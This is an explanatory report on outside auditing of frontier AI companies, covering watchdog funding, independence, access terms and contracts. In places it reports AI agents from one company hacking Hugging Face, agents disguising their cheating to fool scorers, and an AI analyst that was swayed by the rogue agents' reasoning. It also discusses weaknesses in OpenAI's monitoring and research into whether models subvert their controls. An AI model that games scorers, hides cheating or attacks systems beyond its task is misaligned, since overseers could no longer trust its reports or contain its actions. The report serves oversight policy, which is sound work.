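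METR had described a more thorough approach in a July blog post. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers in charge. Investigators would mainly examine how training and working conditions had produced the agents' motives, which the agreement for this investigation did not cover.

The investigators also had to rely on AI to read most of the evidence. At two hours per transcript, which is probably optimistic, three people would have needed about five months to read them all. The investigators mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they did not catch it lying but were not confident they would have noticed.

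Wijk told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. An analyst this credulous will play down misconduct even if it is trying to help. Greenblatt found that the AI's work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. He had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thought that would probably change with future models.

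People can partly remedy this by reading a random sample of transcripts and comparing their conclusions with the AI's. A sample of 59 would very probably reveal a problem that affected 5% of transcripts. Using a second model from another company would also help, although it might accept claims just as readily.

The investigators found that agents often tried to disguise their cheating, but they were mostly trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That is mildly reassuring about their aims. Cotra nevertheless wrote on her own blog that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The report documents the cooperation that worries her, but her estimate is a personal judgment that six days of evidence could not confirm or refute.

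### How far practice has moved

None of these projects has an official assurance level, so the table assigns each a reasonable one. It also includes two other arrangements at OpenAI: a three-week test of its monitoring system by METR and Redwood, and a four-month project that Apollo Research has agreed to carry out.

| Work | Time | Closest level | Main reason it is not higher |
|---|---|---|---|
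| Frontier Risk Report | One-month assessment window | 1, with some of the breadth of 2 | METR relied on the companies' accounts of how they used AI |
| Hugging Face investigation | Six days on site | 1 at most | It covered one week and excluded the safeguards |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring | Three weeks | 1 for time, near 2 for access | It examined one system |
| METR's November review of Anthropic | 11 weeks | Near 2 | It examined one question, using data from Anthropic |
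| Apollo's project at OpenAI | Four months | 2 at best | OpenAI can withhold information and choose which staff Apollo speaks to |

Audit practice has clearly improved since December 2025, when even level 1 audits were new. A level 2 audit needs both deep access and broad scope, but the projects with the deepest access have been narrow, and the broadest project relied more on what the companies said. Level 3 is still far away because no outsider has the authority to examine any decision it chooses for years at a time.

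### What the companies changed

The clearest changes from third-party reviews are to documents. Anthropic corrected many of the problems METR found in the 2025 sabotage report, and METR expected similar revisions after its reviews in March and May 2026. These corrections matter because Anthropic's leaders use such reports to decide whether the company can proceed, but they do not show that a model became safer.

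Tests of working systems have led to more practical repairs. METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, and OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Contracts for these tests should include a second visit to check the fixes, since a company can mistakenly believe it has fixed a weakness.

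OpenAI also published a 38-page report on the Hugging Face incident, with a plan to strengthen its security, and said it had slowed some of its research. The report drew partly on the outside investigation. But OpenAI already had strong reasons to act after its agents attacked another company, so it is hard to tell how much the investigators influenced its response. In November, OpenAI announced work with the outside assessors METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones objected that their access fell short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September.

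There is no public sign that any of the three projects stopped a release, and most of the work came too late to do so. Customers had been using Claude Opus 4.6 for about three months when METR criticised the evidence on automated research in May. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release, when a bad result could still have changed the release decision. A council that wants a watchdog to influence a launch has to involve it before release.

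### Staff and money

The watchdogs have far less money than the companies. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A list of criticisms of Anthropic quoted by thezvi includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, about 7,000 times as much. That ratio overstates the watchdogs' disadvantage, because the deals presumably run for years and a watchdog doesn't need to train frontier models.

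METR would have more trouble finding people for level 3 audits than paying for them. If each audit cost $5 million a year, auditing the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would cost $20 million a year, and METR's $71 million would last about three and a half years. But the Hugging Face investigation had only three investigators, and the test of OpenAI's monitoring had one from each organisation. A level 3 audit would need several teams at each company for years, with specialists in security and biology as well as AI. Governments could not easily do the audits instead, since Brundage and colleagues note that most struggle to hire and keep such experts.

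The cost of computing power also limits watchdogs. The three investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI paid for. An entire level 1 audit might cost that much. As companies run more agents, watchdogs will need either much larger budgets for AI analysis or more help from the companies they are investigating.

A small organisation also has to protect the secrets it receives. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A watchdog with deep access to four developers would be an attractive target, so it would have to spend part of any new money on security before hiring more investigators.

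## Keeping watchdogs independent: money, selection and personal ties

A watchdog that is short of money, staff or computing power can get all three from the companies it examines, but each gives those companies some influence over its findings. Companies also have influence because they can choose a watchdog over a stricter rival, decline to use it again and later hire its staff. Even without a bribe, assessors who know that a harsh report could lose them the next contract have a reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt, and may do so without noticing.

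A hypothetical auditor earns a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years. It finds a weakness that it could call serious or minor. If calling it serious raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor an expected $1.5 million. If it calls the weakness minor and someone later exposes this, it loses $10 million of other business. Softening the report is therefore more profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 15%.

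Each safeguard changes one of these numbers. A fixed term that the company cannot end early reduces what an auditor loses by reporting honestly, checks on the auditor's work make dishonesty more likely to be discovered, and the threat of losing a licence increases the penalty for being caught.

A nonprofit that charges nothing faces a similar choice, but it risks losing access rather than profit. Brundage and colleagues note that developers take part in most assessments voluntarily, so assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead a developer to deny them access to its next model.

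### Who pays

Assessment organisations generally get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI developers. Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they judge, their work can turn into rubber-stamping, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but these bans do little to stop auditors from wanting to please a company that might rehire them.

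METR has one of the strictest funding policies. It takes no payment for its risk assessments and, according to METR, has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its money comes from donors such as the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR seems to have tightened this rule, because its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to some donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. The current rule, as stated to donors, does not mention outside investors in AI companies, who may have just as much to gain from a mild report.

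METR says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and a large amount of free AI use for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. This support is in-kind compensation, and a company could withdraw it after a bad report.

METR could now afford to buy much of this itself. In August 2026 it announced $71 million in commitments. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* puts its staff at about 35, and the $71 million would pay all of them $503,000 a year, the highest salary METR has advertised, for roughly four years. The $400,000 of processing that OpenAI paid for in the Hugging Face investigation is less than 1% of the total. It would be sensible for METR to pay for everyday use and publish the value of any credits it still accepts. But METR can't buy access to an unreleased model on the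 open market, so it would still depend on the developers for that.

Other watchdogs have different arrangements. Transluce is a nonprofit. Apollo Research writes in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it wants the evaluation business to model itself on larger, well-established industries. In most of those industries, the client pays. Commercial testers such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs depend on customer revenue, and AI developers are obvious customers. Outsiders usually can't find out how much a tester was paid for a particular test, because most developers and evaluators negotiate confidential contracts.

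According to Epoch AI's *Support Us*, the research group gets most of its money from grants and donations but also takes some from AI companies such as Google. It also worked with OpenAI to create a leading mathematics benchmark. Epoch discloses these ties, so readers can allow for them when it publishes scores for the same companies' models.

Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay auditors without the money coming directly from the audited company. They don't recommend any of them yet, because there is little evidence about which works, but they want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

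| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Simple, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost | The auditor wants to be rehired |
| All developers, through a levy | No single company controls the auditor's income | The industry may control the fund |
| A regulator's funding pool | The auditor answers to a public body | Political pressure, and budgets that change with governments |
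| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care little about losses above what the policy covers |
| Large customers in sectors such as health care | They want a reliable product | They may ignore harm to people who are not customers |
| Philanthropy | No commercial interest in the result | Unpredictable, and donors have opinions too |

A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $500,000 from a developer with $500 million in revenue, the Illinois threshold for a large developer. That would be enough for a level 1 audit. The same levy would raise $50 million from a company with $50 billion in revenue, which could pay for several teams working all year.

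Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool their resources in an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would get started. The Forum could do this quickly, but if it also picked the assessors, they would have to please the whole industry instead of one company, which could be worse. The companies should pay into the fund but have no vote on how it spends the money.

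Brundage and colleagues think having insurers or regulators pay for audits deserves particular attention. Insurers have a financial reason to measure risk accurately, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one. It has little reason to pay for an audit of the worst cases, which matter most for frontier AI. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. The company funds AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The argument for insurers may still be right, but somebody without a stake in AI insurance should test it.

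Philanthropic funding avoids these commercial interests, though a foundation that worries about AI disasters might prefer alarming results. METR's many donors give it some protection against this. Government money can bring pressure in either direction, depending on whether ministers want to look tough on AI companies or help them beat foreign rivals.

Another safeguard is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. In other industries, the warning level is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees. An auditor with four frontier clients paying $5 million each would need a total income of at least $33 million to stay within the 15% limit, so it would have to earn more than $13 million elsewhere. At 10%, it would have to earn $30 million elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit because it has so few companies. An auditor could also take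 on other kinds of work, but not consulting for the clients it audits, because it might then have to judge its own advice.

METR has a mild version of that problem. It has advised developers on their safety policies and now reviews risk reports that companies write under such policies. It doesn't charge the companies for this, so the conflict comes from pride rather than income. A reviewer who helped design a policy may be slow to conclude that it addresses the wrong questions.

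### The experiment in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on payment comes from factories in India. Gujarat required certain plants to have a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and technical staff checked some of the auditors' measurements by repeating them. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

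Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the choice of more honest auditors can't fully explain the difference.

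Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters. An honest report put these plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely.

The experiment strongly suggests that an auditor's incentives affect what it reports. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. A council that copies only the central payment may not get the same result.

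Repeat measurements, usually called back-checks, should carry over best to frontier AI. A second team could rerun some of the first team's tests on the same version of the model and reread a sample of its interview notes. Repeating a fifth of a $1 million audit might cost around $200,000 more, and another organisation would have to be given secure access, which takes some trouble. The first team should not know in advance which parts the second team will repeat.

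Random assignment is harder to copy because Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could measure smoke, while frontier AI has few developers and few qualified auditors. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer, a random draw will pick the same one two years running a third of the time. An auditor with only four possible clients will also expect to deal with each of them again, perhaps as a consultant or a job applicant. A newly drawn auditor may spend the first months learning how the company works. There would also be too few audits to measure an average effect on honesty, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

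Judging whether a model's safeguards are adequate is also less exact than checking whether a smoke reading exceeds the legal limit, and two honest experts can disagree. Back-checks can catch a false test score much more easily than a generous interpretation of a true one. Honest reports reduced pollution because a regulator was ready to act on them. At an AI company, the board or an outside authority would have to be ready to act on the watchdog's reports.

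### Who chooses the watchdog

A company that chooses its own auditor can shop for a lenient one. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of accepting an inadequate safeguard, and their judgments are independent. A company that asks three of them for a preliminary opinion has a 49% chance of finding at least one who would accept the safeguard. The public would see only that auditor's report. The simplest remedy is to make the company disclose every auditor it approached and why it did not use the others.

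A regulator could choose the auditor instead of the company, as the European Commission can when it appoints experts to evaluate a model under the AI Act. This prevents companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, but the regulator may not know who is competent, and a government could appoint an organisation that shares its politics. As a compromise, an independent body could list qualified auditors for each kind of risk and assign one at random. The company could reject one candidate for a stated reason, such as a past leak or work for a competitor.

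Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, so management can't decide alone whether a review takes place or who does it. This is better than leaving the choice to management, because the trust does not run the business and its members are meant to have no financial interest in it. But approving a reviewer gives the trust less control than finding one, especially if management proposes the names. The trust also has to know enough about the company's risks to ask for a review at the right time. Its powers come from Anthropic's own policy, which the board can change.

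Appointing an auditor for a single term of four or five years, which the company can end early only for serious misconduct, would remove most of the auditor's fear of losing the work. But the company may be stuck with a mediocre auditor, and it has to replace a good one just as that auditor has come to know its systems well. Staggering the terms of two auditors would ease the second problem.

In one encouraging case, METR criticized Anthropic's evidence in May 2026, and the company still gave it much deeper access for the November review. But METR had accepted the overall conclusion in May, so the case doesn't show how a company would react to a reviewer who said its model was too dangerous to use.

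### Who checks the auditors

Accreditation means a recognised body certifies an auditor's competence and can withdraw the certificate. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity or information security. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let academic researchers join audits while the profession is small. California's planned register and designations would do part of this within the state.

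They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron and other companies collapsed in accounting scandals. The AI equivalent would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval. It would inspect audits, fine auditors or refer them for enforcement, and revoke their credentials for serious failures. One way to inspect an audit would be to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

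Such a body could fall under the influence of the AI companies, the auditors or a government. Brundage and colleagues would therefore fill many of its board seats from outside the AI and auditing industries, fund it from several sources, and let several governments appoint and remove members. That seems wise but slow to set up, since each government would want a say. They suggest that, until then, philanthropists, investors, insurers and AI companies fund public studies of audit quality. A useful study would give two auditors the same evidence and see whether they reach the same conclusion, because a safety council can learn very little from a certificate if auditors often disagree.

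A high accreditation standard introduced now could leave only two or three approved auditors, who would then be almost impossible to dismiss.

### Shares, jobs and friends

An assessor who owns shares in a developer loses money if a critical report lowers the share price. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, and would require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They would not ban the whole team from holding shares because so many experts have received shares as pay from AI companies.

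Such shares are hard to sell while a company is private. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) refers to Anthropic's recent "blockbuster IPO". Once any restrictions on sales by early shareholders end, they will have less excuse for keeping their Anthropic shares. But the IPO also means that ordinary index funds may soon own Anthropic. A rule against owning any such fund would exclude nearly everyone with a pension, so disclosure is probably enough for index funds.

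People move in both directions between AI companies and the watchdogs that oversee them. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, Brundage advised OpenAI until October 2024, and METR hired the economist Tom Cunningham from OpenAI in 2025. Former employees make good investigators because they know where a company is likely to have problems, but they may also have friends there or hold a grudge against it.

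Moves towards the companies are more worrying, because an assessor may go easy on a future employer. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) compares the recent flow of outside experts into AI companies to the revolving door between regulators and industry. One example is Dean Ball, who became OpenAI's head of strategic futures a few months after the publication of the auditing proposal he wrote with Brundage and colleagues. Hashim also reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the typical salary of an American professor in economics or philosophy. METR's high salaries reduce the temptation to leave, but smaller watchdogs can't match them.

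The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period, during which someone who leaves a company may not audit it, or someone who audited a company may not work for it. In a small field, this can rule out many of the qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI. If there were 300 and 30 of them arrived each year from developers, a two-year ban on all audits would exclude 60, a fifth of the total. Barring them only from auditing their former employer would be better. A recent employee could also do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor who has no such tie.

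Stopping auditors from leaving to work for a developer is harder, because many of these organisations are in California, which generally doesn't enforce contracts that prevent people from taking a new job. A developer could publicly promise not to hire anyone who had audited it in the past year, or an accrediting body could require this promise before accepting the developer's audits.

Friendship is harder to regulate than other ties. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR's office is in a Berkeley coworking space it shares with various AI safety groups. Ryan Greenblatt, who represented Redwood Research in the Hugging Face investigation alongside two METR employees, is now on METR's staff list. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has given money to both METR and AVERI.

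None of this is improper, and people in a small field will inevitably know each other. But two watchdogs that share friends, donors and assumptions may make the same mistake, so a council should not treat their agreement as two independent opinions. The council could include an assessor from another field, such as aviation safety or bank supervision, who will need help with the technology but would be more likely to ask why everyone accepts a particular argument.

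### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is the first set of standards for outside evaluations of frontier AI. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations founded in December 2025, among them METR, Transluce, AVERI, SecureBio and RAND. METR staff helped write it. As Brundage and colleagues describe the standard, its main provisions on independence are:

- Payment must not depend on the result of the evaluation.
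- The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company.
- The evaluator decides on its own methods, including what to measure, how to draw out a model's abilities and what counts as success or failure.
- The evaluation must identify who carried it out, what it covered, and any limits on access or publication.

The third provision is easy to overlook but may be the most useful, because a company that chooses the tests can often determine the result, even if the evaluator is honest.

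The standard relies heavily on disclosure. Disclosing that an evaluator gets 60% of its income from one developer warns readers to be careful, but the evaluator still needs the money. None of the provisions above covers whether a company can drop a critical evaluator. The organisations that wrote the standard must also follow it, which gives them a reason to leave out rules they would find burdensome. Even so, a safety council can write AEF-1 into its contracts immediately, without waiting for a law or an accrediting body.

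### A checklist for outsiders

An outsider can ask any watchdog the questions below, and should count a refusal to answer against it. The table uses METR as an example because METR publishes more about its funding than most watchdogs do. A watchdog can be useful without a good answer to every question, but if the company it assesses pays it, chooses it and can drop it at will, a favourable report deserves little weight.

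| Question | Reassuring answer | METR in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the assessment? | Somebody with no stake in the company | Donors, and no payment from the company |
| What else does the company provide? | Only what the tests need, with its value published | Access, and free AI use that also supports METR's other work |
| Could the watchdog survive losing its largest funder? | Yes, easily | Probably, as it has many donors |
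| Who chose it, and who can drop it? | A body outside management, for a fixed term | Mostly the developer, though Anthropic's trust can approve reviewers |
| Does it also advise the company? | No | It has advised developers on safety policies |
| Do its lead assessors own shares in the company? | No, and a public register confirms it | It promises to disclose conflicts it cannot remove |
| Have its staff worked for the company, or may they soon? | Not without a waiting period | Some came from developers |
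| Does anyone repeat part of its work? | Yes, a second team with the same access | No routine check is publicly known |
| Has it criticised a company and worked with it again? | Yes, on an important point | Yes, with Anthropic in 2026 |

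## Keeping watchdogs independent: access and the right to publish

A company that can't influence a watchdog through money may still control what the watchdog sees, whom it talks to and what it publishes. Suppose a developer skips a safety test on an internal model in the spring, then releases a well-tested successor in the autumn. A watchdog that tests only the autumn model will find nothing wrong. One that can read the internal records may notice the missing test but be unable to report it because the records are confidential. The engineer who remembers why the team skipped the test may not be on the list of people the watchdog can interview. In each case, an honest watchdog could publish a favourable report.

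One remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model may do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do this kind of work, but the attack on Hugging Face supports its case. An unreleased OpenAI model did most of the hacking, and no test of a finished product would have caught it.

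### Levels of access

A taxonomy of evaluator access that researchers proposed in January 2026 separates access to the model, information about it and the time allowed. It describes three levels:

- At the lowest level, the evaluator has black-box access, which means sending the model requests and reading its answers, and learns very little about how the company built it.
- The middle level adds substantial information and grey-box access, which might include the raw chain of thought or a version without safety filters.
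- The highest level gives white-box access to the model's inner workings, with comprehensive information about its training and safeguards.

These levels are narrower than the AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much people can rely on a whole audit. An evaluator could have white-box access to one model and still know nothing about how the company decides to release it.

### Anthropic's three tiers

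In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give METR "employee-like access". According to CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

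METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, METR can say what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

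METR is so far the only evaluator in the top one of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. They include SecureBio, which tests for biological risks.

Biological findings need careful handling because a detailed account of a weak filter could help someone get past it. A company can address this risk by redacting the dangerous details, but a permission rule lets it withhold the whole report. Under the lowest tier's terms, an evaluator who discovered a gap like the eleven-month one in Anthropic's misuse filter could not tell the public unless Anthropic agreed. A better rule would let the evaluator publish at least that it had found a serious weakness and when the company fixed it.

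Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the inspectors regulators place permanently in the largest banks. METR has more freedom to publish than bank inspectors, who normally keep their findings confidential. But bank inspectors have legal powers and a bank can't send them away, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research came from a separate project with older and looser terms. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

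In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The November redactions therefore don't show how the October terms work in practice. It is also unclear whether the October categories would cover the causes of the acceleration, which Anthropic removed from the November report. The embedded team's first report should show more clearly how narrow the categories are.

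### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI tried a much tighter arrangement in the summer, when METR and Redwood Research tested its monitoring system. According to CNA, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site and gave them devices that "never left the premises". The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff.

OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose any redactions, so readers can't tell whether the summary is complete. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

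On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each has a different task.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether the company's models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. Apollo will see relevant code, training data and the rewards that models received, and can query checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property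 reasons, but not merely because it is unflattering.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a second, broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's plan to spend six weeks examining the quality of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. The team was due to start in early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves each team member and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions.

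Goodfire studies the inner workings of models and will use its software to analyse OpenAI's models during training. This may well be the deepest model access of the four. But OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings and will use them to improve the models. That makes Goodfire closer to a consultant than a watchdog, although it plans to publish some of what it learns. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

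| Arrangement | Subject | Time and staff | Interviews | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR embedded at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, from October 2026 | Anthropic encourages staff to talk freely | No approval needed, and few grounds for redaction |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | How far AI speeds up research | 11 weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff | About 15 | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that |
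| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Monitoring system | Three weeks, two people | Some technical staff | Broad summary only, with no right to disclose redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert controls | Four months, six people | Staff chosen by OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest others | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can explain |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Unclear | Unclear | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
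| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests | Six weeks, from December | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Redactions that it can disclose, but no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Inner workings of models in training | Unclear | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

If all six of Apollo's staff work full-time, they will put in roughly 100 weeks of work, compared with about 28 for METR's November assessment and six for the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring. Apollo's main constraint is therefore likely to be what OpenAI lets it see, rather than time.

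Google and Meta also opened their systems to METR in its industry-wide pilot of February and March 2026. Along with Nvidia and xAI, they have promised under the White House accord to hire an outside auditor, but the accord does not specify how much access the auditor gets.

### Is this employee-like access?

On 12 September, shortly after Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that many AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of that.

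Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read staff messages on Slack. She asked people to imagine working at a company where they could discuss company information only with pre-approved colleagues.

METR's agreement is also narrower than METR wanted. In October it proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, METR said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called the details of the collaboration extremely narrow but thought the four projects were a reasonable first step.

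thezvi makes what may be the most important criticism, which is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. The assessors will study how models behave and how well OpenAI tests them. If managers approved a release without a required test, none of the four has the job of finding out.

OpenAI replies that no standard for embedded evaluation exists yet. A spokesperson told Boise State Public Radio that the company expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

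OpenAI is right that the access is unusual. Few outsiders have had four months to study an unreleased model's training data and rewards. OpenAI and Transluce have also agreed to plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, which gives some support to OpenAI's claim that this is only the start.

But the critics are right about the pledge. Transluce, which has signed one of the agreements and has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The lack of an industry standard is a weak excuse, because Altman had already described the standard he meant to meet, and Anthropic had announced more generous terms for METR a month earlier. OpenAI says the new projects support its commitments under the White House accord, which is plausible because those commitments are much weaker than Altman's pledge.

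The dispute is more intense because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to thezvi, the alleged breach involved sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, and all three had worked closely with the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for two of those investigators.

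Mikita Balesni, another of the three researchers, wrote that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a reasonable confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and managers can be readier to enforce the rule if that employee has annoyed them. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the remaining employees may now be nervous about telling an assessor anything their managers have not clearly allowed them to share.

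### What a contract has to settle

A watchdog has most of its bargaining power before it starts work, because the company wants to announce the partnership. It should settle the scope first, and define it as a question to answer rather than a list of documents to review. If the contract asks whether the company completed every test its policy requires before a release, the evaluator can follow the evidence to another team or an earlier model, which a contract to review eleven named files would not allow.

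The evaluator will still need things that nobody thought of at the start. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Every evaluator should ask for the right to publish this information. This places little burden on a company with nothing to hide, and it helps a safety council decide what to examine next. For example, if a council read that a company had refused 4 of 12 requests, all about internal use, it would know to look into internal use.

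#### Interviews

Limiting an evaluator to a list of approved contacts can defeat an investigation, even unintentionally. Suppose 200 people work on a model and five of them know that a test was skipped. If the company approves 20 people at random, the list has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. If the manager who skipped the test draws up the list, the chance may be close to zero. The contract should let the evaluator choose interviewees from the staff directory and require the company to give a reason for any refusal.

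Employees also need a way to approach the evaluator. If someone who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, it has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule protects the company against careless leaks, but the employer also learns who tried to talk, so a frightened employee will probably stay silent. The contract could instead allow one confidential conversation, after which the evaluator decides whether to ask for formal access to the subject.

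OpenAI also restricts how Apollo can use information from staff. Apollo can't publish anything it learns in a conversation with an employee unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The attestation rule has some merit, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip, and a false claim in a published report could do a lot of damage. For many facts, the rule will just make the evaluator check the logs, which is good practice anyway. But it works badly for facts nobody wrote down, such as a manager telling a team to hurry a test. The request for an attestation may also reveal the source if only two people were in the room. Asking for several attestations at once, some about facts the evaluator can already prove, would make the source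 harder to identify.

#### Redactions

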